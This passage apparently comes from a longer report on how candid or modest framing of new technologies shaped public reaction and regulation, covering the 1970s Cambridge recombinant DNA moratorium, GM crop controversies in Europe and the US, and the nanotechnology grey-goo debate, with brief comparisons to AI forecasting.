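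The board met for more than four months. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that its first chair, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the other members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, laboratory technicians and critics of the research, and then deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. They also wrote that decisions about risky research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

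Two Harvard professors who had publicly debated each other over the laboratory praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said its members had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, objected only that the board's rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's recommendations 9–0. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci voted yes but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines legally binding in the city. It required EK2 bacteria for every P3 experiment and banned more dangerous experiments. Institutions had to train their staff, test new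 organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether laboratory bacteria had survived in workers' guts. A new city committee would inspect laboratories, and violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

### Was it a needless scare?

Berg and colleagues' candor contributed to the Cambridge dispute. The NIH wrote its guidelines at their request, and the guidelines showed the public which experiments scientists considered most dangerous. The 1974 letter also remained useful to opponents for years. When a biotechnology company wanted to open a laboratory in neighboring Somerville in 1981, an alderman reminded its scientists that people like them had found the work frightening five years earlier. "How do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" he asked. The company gave up on the site.

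But the letter was two years old when the *Phoenix* published its story, and nobody in Cambridge's government had acted on it. The immediate causes of the dispute were a particular building, a barely publicized meeting and Harvard scientists who disagreed in public. Sullivan wrote that the issue had reached the council because of "a dispute within the scientific community". This fits Kasperson and colleagues' expectation that disagreement among experts makes a hazard seem worse. The disagreement would probably have happened even if Berg had said nothing, because Pollack and others had already objected and the 1973 conference had published its own letter.

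Ann Arbor, Michigan, is a useful comparison with Cambridge. Its residents had as much opportunity to hear about the 1974 letter, and a university there also planned a recombinant DNA laboratory. Faculty members raised objections in early 1976, and the university held a two-day forum with experts from around the country, which drew more than 600 people. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the coming NIH guidelines. If the letter alone had been enough to cause Cambridge's moratorium, Ann Arbor should have been about as likely to get one. The difference may have come from Michigan's more open forum, or from Cambridge's mayor.

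The moratorium also stopped less research than its fame suggests. Dalton reported that Harvard's P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, so the halt mainly affected MIT, which already had one. The ordinance may have hindered scientists more. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city prohibited work the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delays in Cambridge and took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

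The scare looks needless mainly in hindsight. By late 1977, researchers had done more than 250 investigations and found no sign of harm, and experts in infectious disease largely agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become a dangerous germ. Some of the scientists behind the 1974 letter then concluded that their fears had been exaggerated. In 1974, however, there was almost no evidence either way, and scientists could get it only by doing experiments, so containment was a sensible way to begin. Some of the alarm may still have been avoidable. Fredrickson notes that a working group at Asilomar had already estimated how unlikely the laboratory strain was to become dangerous, but that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the calculations. A similar analysis did not persuade scientists to dismiss that danger until 1977.

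### The federal bills and the local laws

In 1977 a federal law on recombinant DNA research seemed likely. An interagency task force had recommended comprehensive legislation, partly because the NIH guidelines did not bind companies. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, reluctantly concluded that some legislation was inevitable, though the idea of officials deciding what scientists could investigate alarmed him (*Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research*). Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a National Recombinant DNA Safety Regulation Commission. G. Willard Fornell, a University of Minnesota administrator, called the commission's title "a tip off of things to come" (*Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, 1977).

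The federal bills of 1977 and 1978 all failed after scientists, including some who had called for the pause, lobbied against them. They argued that public health law already gave the government enough authority and that a new law would create an expensive bureaucracy and slow medical research. Altman also turned against regulation he had once proposed, but the biologists could cite three years of experiments. They had also said in 1975 that the precautions should change as assessments of the risk changed. At the end of 1978, the NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines for the first time.

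The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with doing much to calm the public and helping the research proceed safely. The containment plan probably did help, because it let Congress leave the matter to the NIH without leaving the research unregulated. But the bills failed just as the danger began to look much smaller and researchers were isolating medically useful genes, such as the one for insulin. Congress might have lost interest for those reasons even if the scientists had been less candid. If a laboratory accident had made people ill in 1977, the guidelines alone might not have prevented a law.

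The plan also did not prevent the Cambridge moratorium, which the council imposed two weeks after the NIH released its guidelines. Opinion in Cambridge shifted after a board of people with no stake in the research questioned the scientists at length and wrote its own conditions. Residents may have needed both the plan and an independent check on it. The board needed the NIH's categories to work as quickly as it did, and people who distrusted Harvard would not have accepted the university's own assurance of safety.

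The scientists' candor also didn't prevent lasting local regulation of recombinant DNA. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had their own rules by 2024. Many biotechnology companies came to want such rules. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge, despite the city's strict ordinance, because Cambridge had already been through a public dispute that neighboring cities might still face. Banks and landlords later asked for proof that a company had passed the city's review. The industry's state association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's.

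Weinberg expected frightened people to be hard to "unscare", but Cambridge seems to have calmed down within a few years. When Biogen applied to expand there in 1982, no residents came to the hearings to object. They may have decided the work was safe, or wanted the jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci had voted against Biogen's first plans in 1981. Before a vote in 1982, he told another company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge.

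### What the scientists left out

Critics of Asilomar object more to who took part and what they discussed than to what the scientists said. Berg chose the participants. Sixteen reporters attended, but only after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, could have improved the discussion of that threat but was absent.

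Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed an older debate. In the 1960s, prominent scientists, including Lederberg, had speculated publicly about cloning people and improving human heredity. By the late 1970s, molecular biologists were dismissing such ideas as science fiction when members of the public raised them. The Cambridge board also had a narrow task, and its members wrote that the "profound philosophical issues" lay outside it. Leaving those issues aside made agreement easier but did not settle them. In West Germany, where people connected genetic engineering with Nazi eugenics, the argument became far more intense in the 1980s than it had been in the United States.

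The scientists spoke openly about laboratory accidents but said much less about how their technique might change society. A focused warning was easier to act on, because laboratories can use filters or weakened bacteria to reduce the chance of an escape, but these measures don't resolve whether people should alter human genes. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but they left most of those problems for later, including any from genetically modified crops.

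## Genetically modified crops: a product presented as nothing new

Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops in the mid-1990s, about twenty years after Asilomar. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species, for example to help the plant survive a weedkiller. Berg and colleagues had publicly warned of a possible danger, but the crop companies and American regulators described GM crops as the latest form of plant breeding.

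Presenting GM crops as nothing new did not prevent a backlash in Europe, where supermarkets stopped selling GM foods and governments stopped approving new ones for about six years. In the United States, the crops were largely accepted without difficulty.

### The case that GM food was not new

In its May 1992 *Statement of Policy*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, called the new techniques "extensions at the molecular level of traditional methods". It knew of no evidence that GM foods as a class were more dangerous than others, so it would judge each food by its contents rather than how it was made. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains that the agency presumed GM foods to be safe and did not require companies to submit them for review before sale. The main exception was food containing something very unlike what people already ate, such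 as a new protein sweetener.

The FDA's approach was consistent with substantial equivalence, an idea that experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were then developing. A regulator compares a GM food with its ordinary counterpart, including its nutrients, toxins and allergens. It treats the two as equally safe if they match and examines any differences. *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000) describes a case where a difference mattered. In 1995 a seed company added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make better animal feed. It abandoned the project after its tests on blood from nine people showed signs of an allergic reaction.

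The OECD's experts concluded in 1993 that GM foods did not need "a different standard of safety", in a passage reproduced by the farm policy group IATP. Their conclusion was about how to test food, but GM crops that passed every test could still change how farmers used weedkillers or who controlled the seed supply.

The FDA applied the same reasoning to labels. A company would have to label a tomato containing a peanut protein, because it could harm people with allergies, but did not have to disclose genetic modification itself. Calgene, a small Californian company, still chose to label its GM tomato when sales began in 1994, with brochures promising "Summertime Taste", according to Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*. Calgene was offering shoppers a better tomato. The GM soybeans and corn that followed mainly helped farmers, so shoppers reading a label would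 have learned about a change without seeing a reason to want it.

Opponents of compulsory labels, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, feared that shoppers would read them as warnings. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the industry, says companies have spent more than $100 million since 2012 on American publicity and lobbying to defend their products, though this also covered pesticides. *Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil* reports that polls in the United States consistently found that about 90% of people wanted labels. It also describes a public consultation in Canada on GM salmon, where companies' apparent reluctance to label added to participants' distrust.

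### Unlabeled soybeans in Europe

Soybeans that could survive Roundup, a weedkiller made by the American company Monsanto, reached Europe in 1996, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans. In March of that year, after years of assurances that British beef was safe, the British government had admitted a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and a fatal brain disease in humans. Slovic's work on how easily trust is lost suggests that people would doubt the next official assurance about food.

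McCarthy (1998) reported in *Public rejects genetically modified food* that supermarket executives were angry that mixing the beans left their customers no choice. The decision to mix them made sense if they were equivalent, since there is no reason to pay for separate ships and silos for identical goods. Utility executives had reasoned similarly when they treated a nuclear plant as "just another generating station". In both industries, presenting the technology as nothing new affected what companies did as well as what they told the public, and their choices gave critics a real grievance.

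Monsanto responded in June 1998 with a £1 million newspaper campaign that combined reassurance with a utopian promise. One advertisement began by calling food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and telling readers they should hear every one. Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation* reported that the campaign invited readers to contact organisations that opposed the company. The advertisements also promised healthier food, less pesticide use and a cleaner environment, according to Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*.

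The invitation to hear other opinions did not impress the critics. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, called the campaign "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge". That December, Monsanto withdrew an advertisement after the president of the National Farmers Union found that the company had altered a quotation from him. Tasker (1998), in *Gill’s fury at Monsanto ad*, reported that Monsanto had added "greatest" to his description of the technology's potential and left out part of what he said.

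In August 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority, which polices British advertisements, upheld four complaints against Monsanto and rejected most of the others. It told the company to stop claiming that it had tested the safety of its crops for 20 years, when it had evidence for only 16 (McCann, 1999, *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*). Another upheld complaint concerned the main argument for modest framing, that gene technology is an extension of traditional breeding. Monsanto (1999) acknowledged in a statement of apology that it had quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed about this. The FDA had based its 1992 policy on the same argument.

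### The leaked polls and Shapiro's admission

Monsanto's own research showed that the campaign had gone badly. The company had hired Stan Greenberg, who had polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, and in November 1998 someone leaked his analysis to Greenpeace. The share of Britons who called GM foods "unacceptable" had risen from 35% in 1997 to 44% before the summer of 1998 and 51% that autumn. Greenberg wrote that the collapse in public support had "overwhelmed" the advertising.

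Nine of the 16 points of this decline came before the summer, so the advertisements didn't start it. They may have sped it up or slowed it down, but the polls can't isolate their effect, because the Prince of Wales also attacked GM food twice that year and the government's wildlife agency called for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. Politicians were more favorable than the public, and half of the members of Parliament Greenberg surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

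Greenberg's focus groups provide better evidence about the effect of reassurance. Telling participants that British food safety agencies had approved Monsanto's seed reduced their support, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. Greenberg also interviewed managers at six supermarket chains and found them "very open to a moratorium", because it would spare them from deciding the issue in their stores.

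In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference in London by video link that the company had "irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded", The Irish Times reported in *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*. According to Specter, Shapiro said Monsanto had seen its job as persuading people and that "too often we forgot to listen." Officials promoting nanotechnology later wanted to avoid a similar backlash.

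Shapiro had sometimes made grand claims for the technology. He told Specter that this was "an important moment in human history" and described foods that would replace drugs. According to Kilman and Burton (1999), he had imagined crops that could lower cholesterol, prevent night blindness in India and produce blood substitutes. Europeans could therefore hear GM food described both as nothing new and as a revolution, much as lawmakers complained that AI executives alternate between predicting prosperity and predicting doom. These mixed messages make GM crops a less clean test of modest framing than the FDA's policy alone would suggest.

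Claims about food safety, such as that the soybeans were equivalent to conventional ones, also did not address people's objections to Monsanto's power or their fear that a company would control the seed supply. In May 1998 Monsanto offered $1.9 billion for a cottonseed company that shared a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers who grew these crops would have had to buy new seed every year. A Canadian environmental group named the technology "the Terminator". In 1999 Shapiro promised never to use it, though Monsanto did not own the patent and nobody had made the technology work.

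### A moratorium that governments could not call one

European Union (EU) countries had to approve GM products jointly, and they approved none after October 1998. In June 1999 France asked for a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that it would be illegal, The Independent reported. France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg then said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. They cited "the need to restore public and market confidence", according to Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a record from the Danish parliament. Seven other governments promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". Germany's environment minister said the result would be a de facto moratorium, although "legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOs* (1999)).

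The new rules on labeling and tracing took full effect in April 2004. The next month, the European Commission approved imports of a Syngenta GM sweetcorn, the first GM food approved since April 1998. CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop* quotes the health commissioner, David Byrne, as saying that food safety was "not an issue" and that the question was one of consumer choice. So the Commission agreed with the companies that the sweetcorn was safe, but still held that buyers needed to be told it was genetically modified.

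The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that there was a moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been one from at least June 1999 until August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The ruling was narrow. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay but rejected the other claims against it. It also ruled against bans that individual countries had kept on products the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe.

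Neither the labels nor the ruling brought the industry back. Monsanto had effectively closed its European GM business in 2003, and Bayer gave up trying to grow GM corn commercially in Britain in 2004. The EU did not approve another GM crop for growing until 2010, when it approved a potato for industrial starch.

### Why Americans resisted less

By 1999, GM varieties made up half of the American soybean crop and more than a third of the corn. American shoppers had received much the same message as Europeans, and their food was also unlabeled, but they didn't react in the same way. Presenting the crops as nothing new therefore can't have caused the European backlash by itself, though it clearly didn't prevent it.

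The most popular explanation for the resistance is that food scares had destroyed Europeans' trust in official science. Julia Moore, a scholar at the Wilson Center in Washington, traces much of the resistance to events with "no direct link to genetic engineering", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*. Greenberg's focus groups fit this explanation well, since a regulator's approval could hardly reduce support among people who trusted the regulator. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, told Reuters Events that the BSE explanation is "extraordinarily Anglo-centric", because people also opposed GM food in places where BSE had not been an issue, such as Japan. He had a reason to prefer a different explanation, as he thought Greenpeace won because it was right. But the opposition in Japan suggests that BSE made the British reaction worse but was not necessary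 for opposition.

Trade explains less of the backlash. About a third of America's $46 billion in food exports came from GM seed, so its government had a strong reason to fight the moratorium. Some Americans suspected that Europe was protecting its own farmers, but that doesn't explain why British supermarkets were angry. European companies also lost business, and Novartis and AstraZeneca were preparing to combine and sell their farming divisions.

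Organised campaigns probably mattered more, especially because supermarkets were a convenient target. Melchett said that "the battleground was really with the retailers". A few supermarket chains could remove the products themselves, so Greenpeace did not need a majority in Parliament. One chain, Iceland, banned GM ingredients and others followed. Britain also had fiercely competitive national newspapers, which could make a local story national within hours. But the campaigners also needed an audience that was ready to worry. Nigel Hawkes, who was science editor of the *Times*, recalled that he had written about the environmental effects of GM crops for years and that almost nobody noticed until 1998.

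People on both sides of the Atlantic also had little to gain from the first GM crops. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, used a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries to ask whether fear of the risks or doubt about the benefits mattered more. They divided respondents into four groups:

- 62% saw risks and no benefits, and 83% of this group opposed GM food.
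- 18% saw both risks and benefits, and 52% of this group wanted to encourage it.
- 14% saw benefits and no risks, and 81% of this group wanted to encourage it.
- 6% saw neither.

About half of the people who saw risks were willing to support GM food if they also saw benefits. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that better information about risk would do little to persuade people who saw no point in the product. Even an honest claim that GM food is the same as ordinary food gives shoppers no reason to accept the slightest risk to eat it. However, American shoppers gained no more from the soybeans than Europeans did, so a lack of benefits can't explain why Americans resisted less.

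Americans may have known less about what they were eating. Without labels, shoppers couldn't tell which products contained GM ingredients, and there was no BSE scandal to make them ask. Demand for disclosure grew later, and in their 2016 sessions, legislators in 25 states considered 70 bills on labeling GM food. Presenting GM crops as nothing new may have postponed American opposition for about fifteen years rather than prevented it. The delay still helped the companies a great deal, because by then GM crops were a normal part of American farming.

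### What happened when Vermont required labels

Vermont was the only state where compulsory labels reached store shelves. From July 1, 2016, packaged foods had to carry a phrase such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the requirement within the month, but the labels stayed on many packages for some time.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. Answers ran from 1 (most favorable) to 5 (most opposed or concerned). The table gives the averages.

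| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (labels on shelves) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Across all the surveys before the labels, average opposition in Vermont was 0.62 points higher than in the rest of the country. Afterwards it was 0.34 points higher, a relative fall of 0.28 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected the whole country equally. The result hardly changed when Kolodinsky and Lusk adjusted for age, education, income and politics.

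Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow different trends. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels, so the model assumes it would have kept rising, which doubles the estimated effect to 0.59 points. They then divided this by the level of opposition after labeling. Dividing it by the level the model predicted without labels, the usual way to calculate a fall, gives 16%. The simple 0.28-point difference is a fall of about 7%.

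Even the smaller estimate depends heavily on two surveys. Vermont's opposition was unusually high in March 2016 and unusually low that November. By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as in March 2014, so the labels' effect may have been brief, or something else may have caused the swing. The surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard. Comparing changes deals with this only if answers to both questions would have moved in the same way without the labels. Because the estimate relies on a single state, a local cause is also hard to rule out.

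Still, there is no sign that the labels frightened people, which was the main objection to them. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may have given shoppers a sense of control or increased their trust, but their data can't show which. Lusk also suggests, in Wallheimer's account of the study for Purdue University, that shoppers who saw the label on a familiar brand may have decided that if the company accepted GM ingredients, they could too. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* likewise reports that labels did not change what students chose to eat, even though many disliked GM food.

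A label is much milder than a candid forecast, because it discloses how a company made a product without predicting harm. The Vermont result is therefore better evidence for telling people what they are buying than for warning them about the future. Timing may also matter, since Vermont's labels appeared on foods that Americans had eaten for twenty years without obvious ill effects, while Europe's came after most shoppers had already decided against the product.

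## Nanotechnology: a radical vision set aside

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually below 100 nanometers, which is about 1/800 the width of a human hair. Monsanto had called GM crops ordinary and revolutionary at the same time, whereas nanotechnology's promoters changed their message over time. The field's best-known early advocate forecast enormous benefits and a possible end to life on Earth. By the early 2000s, leading scientists were dismissing that forecast, and most of the field was working on new materials. Campaigners demanded a moratorium, but no government imposed a broad one.

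### Assemblers and grey goo

In the mid-1980s Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the word "nanotechnology" for machines that did not exist. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build objects by positioning molecules precisely so that they react. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, writes that Drexler expected them to make possible, among other things, pollution-free manufacturing of almost anything, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system.

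The book also had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Assemblers would be most useful if they could build more assemblers, but a machine that copies itself can also multiply out of control. If every assembler made one copy of itself an hour, a single assembler would become nearly 17 million after a day and about 280 trillion after two. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

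Drexler's forecast was candid, and he responded to the danger by proposing a defensive shield of nanomachines and co-founding the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. He also argued that the danger made American research more urgent. Although he had books to sell, he had no assemblers to sell, so his warning was harder to dismiss as marketing than Amodei's would later be.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and one of the book's most influential readers, became seriously alarmed only years later. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that the book left him calm about the future, although he knew of the dangers and raised ethical concerns at a nanotechnology conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that assemblers might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single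 molecules had become practical. He reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that could lead to them. He also rejected Drexler's shield because it might attack the biosphere. Joy had known about the dangers for years, so he was alarmed mainly by the nearer date. Menon and Zhang found that nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs, but Joy was one unusually expert reader considering a much worse outcome than job loss.

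### The next industrial revolution

The American government had begun promoting nanotechnology a few months before Joy's essay appeared. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would raise federal spending on nanotechnology research from $270 million to $495 million a year. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution", described possible breakthroughs such as a memory device no bigger than a sugar cube that could hold everything in the Library of Congress, and materials ten times stronger than steel.

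This was close to a utopian promise, though Clinton said some of the goals might take 20 years or more. The council's summary mentioned harm only as unspecified "potential problems". The budget set aside $28 million, less than 6% of the total, for ethical, legal and social questions and worker training combined.

The official message therefore dropped most of the dangers in Drexler's forecast but kept its scale. It still promised an industrial revolution, so it was not a full retreat to modest framing.

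### "You have scared our children"

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, was a leading advocate of the national program. He believed the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless, and he credited Drexler's book with starting his interest in the field. But he did not think assemblers were physically possible, and he feared that talk of their dangers would lead the public to stop supporting nanotechnology. In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between the two men.

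They began with an objection Smalley had made in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved in a chemical reaction and control it. These fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that his assemblers had no such fingers and would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do in living cells.

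Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials modern technology needs. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together without any liquid. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together this way would usually produce the wrong reaction.

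Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 students near Houston and had read 30 of the essays they wrote beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

About 15 school essays are weak evidence of public alarm, and Drexler may not have been its direct cause. The novelist Michael Crichton had published *Prey* a year earlier, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* describes how the novel borrowed from Drexler's vision to portray a similar doomsday. Kasperson and colleagues' account of amplification would lead us to expect this, since a novelist has good reason to keep the frightening part of a forecast and leave out the shield.

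Drexler had argued the opposite in his first letter, writing that trying to calm people with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose other scientists to "a destructive backlash". That backlash has not come, but this hardly tests his prediction, because nobody has built an assembler that would prove Smalley wrong. Smalley's reassurance also seems to have been honest, in that it matched what he expected, though it was convenient for someone seeking research funds.

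Drexler then backed away from the most frightening part of his forecast. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) announced a paper in which he explained that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" but insisted that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns. He complained that an Australian newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear, then two sentences later reported him warning about powerful new weapons.

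### A moratorium on sunscreen ingredients

While Drexler and Smalley argued about hypothetical machines, campaigners objected to products already on sale. In July 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had fought GM crops, called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It cited a claim that nanoparticles had been found in the livers of laboratory animals, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002).

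ETC Group widened its demands in January 2003. *The Big Down* (ETC Group, 2003) warned that nanotechnology was developing in an almost total "political and regulatory vacuum". Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group also wanted to stop all research on molecular manufacturing. The group was therefore opposing both the imagined machines and existing nanomaterials.

ETC Group's case for a moratorium in April 2003 was mostly about the materials. *Size Matters!* pointed out that manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles in cosmetics and sunscreens, including some for babies. Regulators did not test a nano-sized ingredient if they had already approved the same chemical in larger particles. The FDA had reasoned in a similar way about GM food.

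The ETC Group also quoted the promoters' own forecast. The National Science Foundation had estimated that the new industrial revolution would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and the group argued that something so large needed oversight. Sanders later used Hassabis's forecast about AI in the same way.

Some people who took assemblers seriously also opposed the moratorium. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a global shutdown would drive research underground and create a dangerous black market, according to Nanotechnology Now. Governments kept funding the research. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts U.S. federal spending on nanotechnology at about $20.9 billion between 2001 and 2015.

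### Targeted rules in Britain

In June 2003 the British government asked the national academies of science and engineering to study nanotechnology. Campaigners at Corporate Watch (2004) suspected that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and described the industrial uses so far as "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They did not extend this modest framing to every risk. They concluded that some nanoparticles would probably be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical, so the ETC Group was right that size matters. They attributed the difference to nanoparticles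 having more surface on which reactions can happen. Cutting a cube into cubes a tenth as wide, for example, gives ten times the total surface.

The academies' recommendations concentrated on free particles, meaning those that can get into air, water or skin because nothing holds them in place:

- Laboratories and workplaces should restrict people's exposure to airborne carbon nanotubes, which might have toxic properties like those of asbestos.
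- Factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible.
- Companies should publish the safety data and test methods for nanoparticles in cosmetics.
- Nobody should use free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater, at least until researchers knew more about their effects on the environment.

The last of these was a moratorium on only one use, which had an identifiable hazard, much as Berg and colleagues had paused two types of experiment in 1974. The academies also asked for £5–6 million a year for ten years to study the risks.

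A survey for the academies found that only 29% of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer a definition. Of those who could, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% thought it would make life worse. So about 13% of the public could offer a definition and thought nanotechnology would improve life.

### How people with different values read the same facts

American polls found a similar pattern, and some researchers inferred that the rest of the public would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues tested this in December 2006 and reported the results in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 Americans read a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the definition plus one paragraph on benefits and one on risks. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster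 computers and better treatments for disease. The risks included harm from breathing in particles and invisible devices that could invade people's privacy.

Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, on a four-point scale with higher numbers more favorable. Kahan and colleagues had also measured participants' values. Individualists like markets and private choice, while communitarians tend to see business as a symbol of unrestrained self-interest. Hierarchical people are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians resent industry as a source of inequality.

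| Group | Definition only | With balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information had no effect on average opinion, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Familiarity did not seem to make people favorable either. Among those who read only the definition, 81% of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those familiar with it also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power. Learning about nanotechnology could hardly explain that, so it is more likely that people who are relaxed about technology are the first to read about nanotechnology.

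The effects were fairly small. The gap between the last two groups in the table shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. On average, only about 90 people of each of the four combined types read the extra paragraphs, and the researchers tested for differences only in the direction they had predicted. Critics also say this line of research does not define culture clearly, according to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*.

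If the result holds for AI, a developer's candid forecast could leave average opinion unchanged while giving opponents of big business another reason to organise. County councils might notice this opposition even though it would not show up in a national poll.

In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), David Rejeski, who directed a project that helped fund a study described there, said that how information is presented could "make or break this technology". The study compared giving people information with giving them almost none. It did not vary the presentation, so it did not show this. An earlier telephone experiment used ten different descriptions. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* reports that descriptions of only the risks or only the benefits changed how people weighed the two. The texts that these accounts describe did not mention grey goo, and neither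 experiment measured support for a moratorium.

According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, John Gastil, another of Kahan's colleagues, thought views might eventually divide as they had over nuclear power or climate change. That does not seem to have happened to the same degree. *Contested science*, a later experiment, used nanotechnology as its example of a topic less contested than climate change.

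### Did softer language prevent a backlash?

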